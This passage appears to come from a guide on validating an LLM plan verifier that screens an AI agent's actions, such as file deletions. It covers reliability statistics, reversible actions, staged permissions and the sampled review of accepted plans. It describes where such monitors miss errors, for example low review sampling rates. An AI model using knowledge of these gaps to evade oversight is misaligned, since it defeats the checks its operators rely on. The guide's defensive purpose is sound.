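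### Why testing can't prove that disasters are very rare

Most tests could never confirm that a verifier meets the 99.99% threshold for $50,000 of harm. Safety engineers faced this problem decades ago with aircraft software, for which regulators wanted failure rates of around one in a billion.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

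They allow one exception, for systems that act rarely but run quickly in tests. If a system makes one decision a day and engineers can test ten a second, the same demonstration takes about 1.3 years. A plan verifier is such a system, since an office could run a year's plans through it in an afternoon. But each test needs a correct verdict to compare with, and people take much longer to produce those verdicts.

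The number of catastrophic plans limits the test even more. By the 3/*n* rule from the previous section, showing that a verifier misses fewer than one catastrophic plan in 10,000 requires about 30,000 such plans without a miss. Hardly any planner produces that many, so testers would have to plant errors in nearly all of them, and verifiers may catch planted errors more easily than real ones.

A clean record in use is also weak evidence. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), considered an observer who has no other grounds for confidence in a system. Applied to plans, their formula says that after *m* plans without a failure:

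chance that the next *k* plans also run without a failure = *m* / (*m* + *k*)

After 1,000 clean plans, the chance that the next 1,000 are also clean is 50%, and the chance that the next 10,000 are all clean is 9%. An observer can expect better odds only if they have good reasons for confidence besides this record.

The office also can't multiply the verifier's failure rate by a person's to get a tiny combined rate, unless their errors are independent. Butler and Finelli show that independence is hard to confirm. Suppose three programs vote, each fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failures. Engineers who then assumed independence would estimate the system's failure rate at about three failures in 100 million hours, which is more than 300 times too low.

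In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after 20 years and found that their main argument still held. Faster computers had made much longer tests possible, but this shifted the doubt to whether the tests, including their source of correct answers, could be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to being credited with a fixed limit on what engineers can show, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, because that limit depends on the system and the evidence engineers can collect.

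Safety standards for conventional software reflect the same difficulty. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, recommends statistical testing, most strongly for its highest safety level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The standard therefore relies heavily on recommended development practices. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that its users still had not agreed on how reliable a system is when its developers follow those practices. Similarly, an office that follows a recommended procedure for its verifier would not know from that alone how reliable the verifier is, and would still need its own measurements.

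### Protecting against the worst plans

The most effective step is often to make the harm reversible. Suppose the server keeps deleted files for 30 days in a holding area the planner can't access. A bad deletion then costs $200 of restoration work instead of $50,000. In the table, the lowest available loss falls from $14,400 to $1,700 per 1,000 plans, with the same planner and verifier. This doesn't work for actions such as sending an email or a payment, but the office can delay those for an hour to give someone time to cancel them.

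For the few actions that must be permanent, the office can add a program that enforces one precise rule, such as that no file can be deleted without a confirmed backup copy. Samani and Atkeson note that such a program works no matter how often the language model is wrong, but it blocks only the violations that its own model of the situation can predict.

A simple program also makes the combined miss rate easier to justify. Burns and Littlewood's *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* builds on an approach by Littlewood and Rushby that combines two different systems without measuring how their errors depend on each other. One of the two is simple enough that it may contain no faults at all, and a program without faults can't share the other's errors. Suppose the verifier misses 17% of plans that delete an only copy, and engineers put the chance of any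 fault in the backup rule's code at 1%. The chance that both let such a plan through is then at most 0.17%. The 1% is the engineers' judgement, and they have to support it with proofs, reviews and tests.

In their survey, Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's whole task. They gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty, mostly because each rests on one or two studies. A narrow rule about one kind of deletion is much easier to get right than a general check that a plan is safe.

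The office can also extend the agent's permissions in stages. It might first let the agent only list files, then move them to the holding area, and finally delete up to 50 a day from one folder. The daily limit caps the damage if the verifier misses something. Under the formula for clean records, if 1,000 clean plans are the only evidence, there is a 91% chance that the next 100 will all be clean but only a 9% chance that the next 10,000 will be, which is a reason to extend permissions in small steps.

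### When to measure again, and what to monitor

A measured error rate applies to one combination of planner, verifier, prompt, documents and tasks. Changing any of them requires a new measurement, though some changes take less work to handle than others.

| What changed | What the office should do |
|---|---|
| Planner | Label a sample of the new planner's plans, because the old sample contains another model's errors |
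| Verifier or its prompt | Rerun the labelled plans and set the confidence threshold again |
| Document store | Update the labels first, since a new rule can make a good plan bad, then rerun the plans |
| Mix of tasks | Label plans for the new tasks |

A verifier's error rate can vary widely between experiments. GPT-4 accepted 18.6% of bad block-stacking plans in the experiment by Stechly and colleagues described earlier, but 84% in the one that Samani and Atkeson cite. GPT-4 had already criticized and revised the plans in the second experiment once, which may explain much of the difference.

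Several parts of a system often change at once. Samani and Atkeson describe a team that moved its AI agents to a new 3D printer and found that the agents' documentation had changed too, which made it hard to tell what had affected their performance. An office should therefore log the version of every component with each verdict. Providers can also update a model without notice. Running the same 100 labelled plans through the verifier every week would reveal a large change in the verifier, but not a change in the planner.

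After release, the most important thing to monitor is a random sample of accepted plans. An office that stops checking accepted plans because they are nearly always good won't notice if they get worse. If people review a random 2% of accepted plans after they have run, an average of 50 bad plans will run by the time a reviewer finds one, compared with 10 if they review 10%. If a plan includes irreversible actions, people have to review it before it runs.

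The office can watch for some problems without expert labels by tracking how often the verifier rejects plans, how often it passes them to a person, how many attempts each job takes and how often the document search returns nothing. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to label a new sample. Steady figures are less informative, because a new planner whose errors are harder to spot might leave them all unchanged. The office should also track its reviewers' approval rate and occasionally add a known bad plan to their queue, because the expected-loss table depends on their error rate as well as the verifier's.
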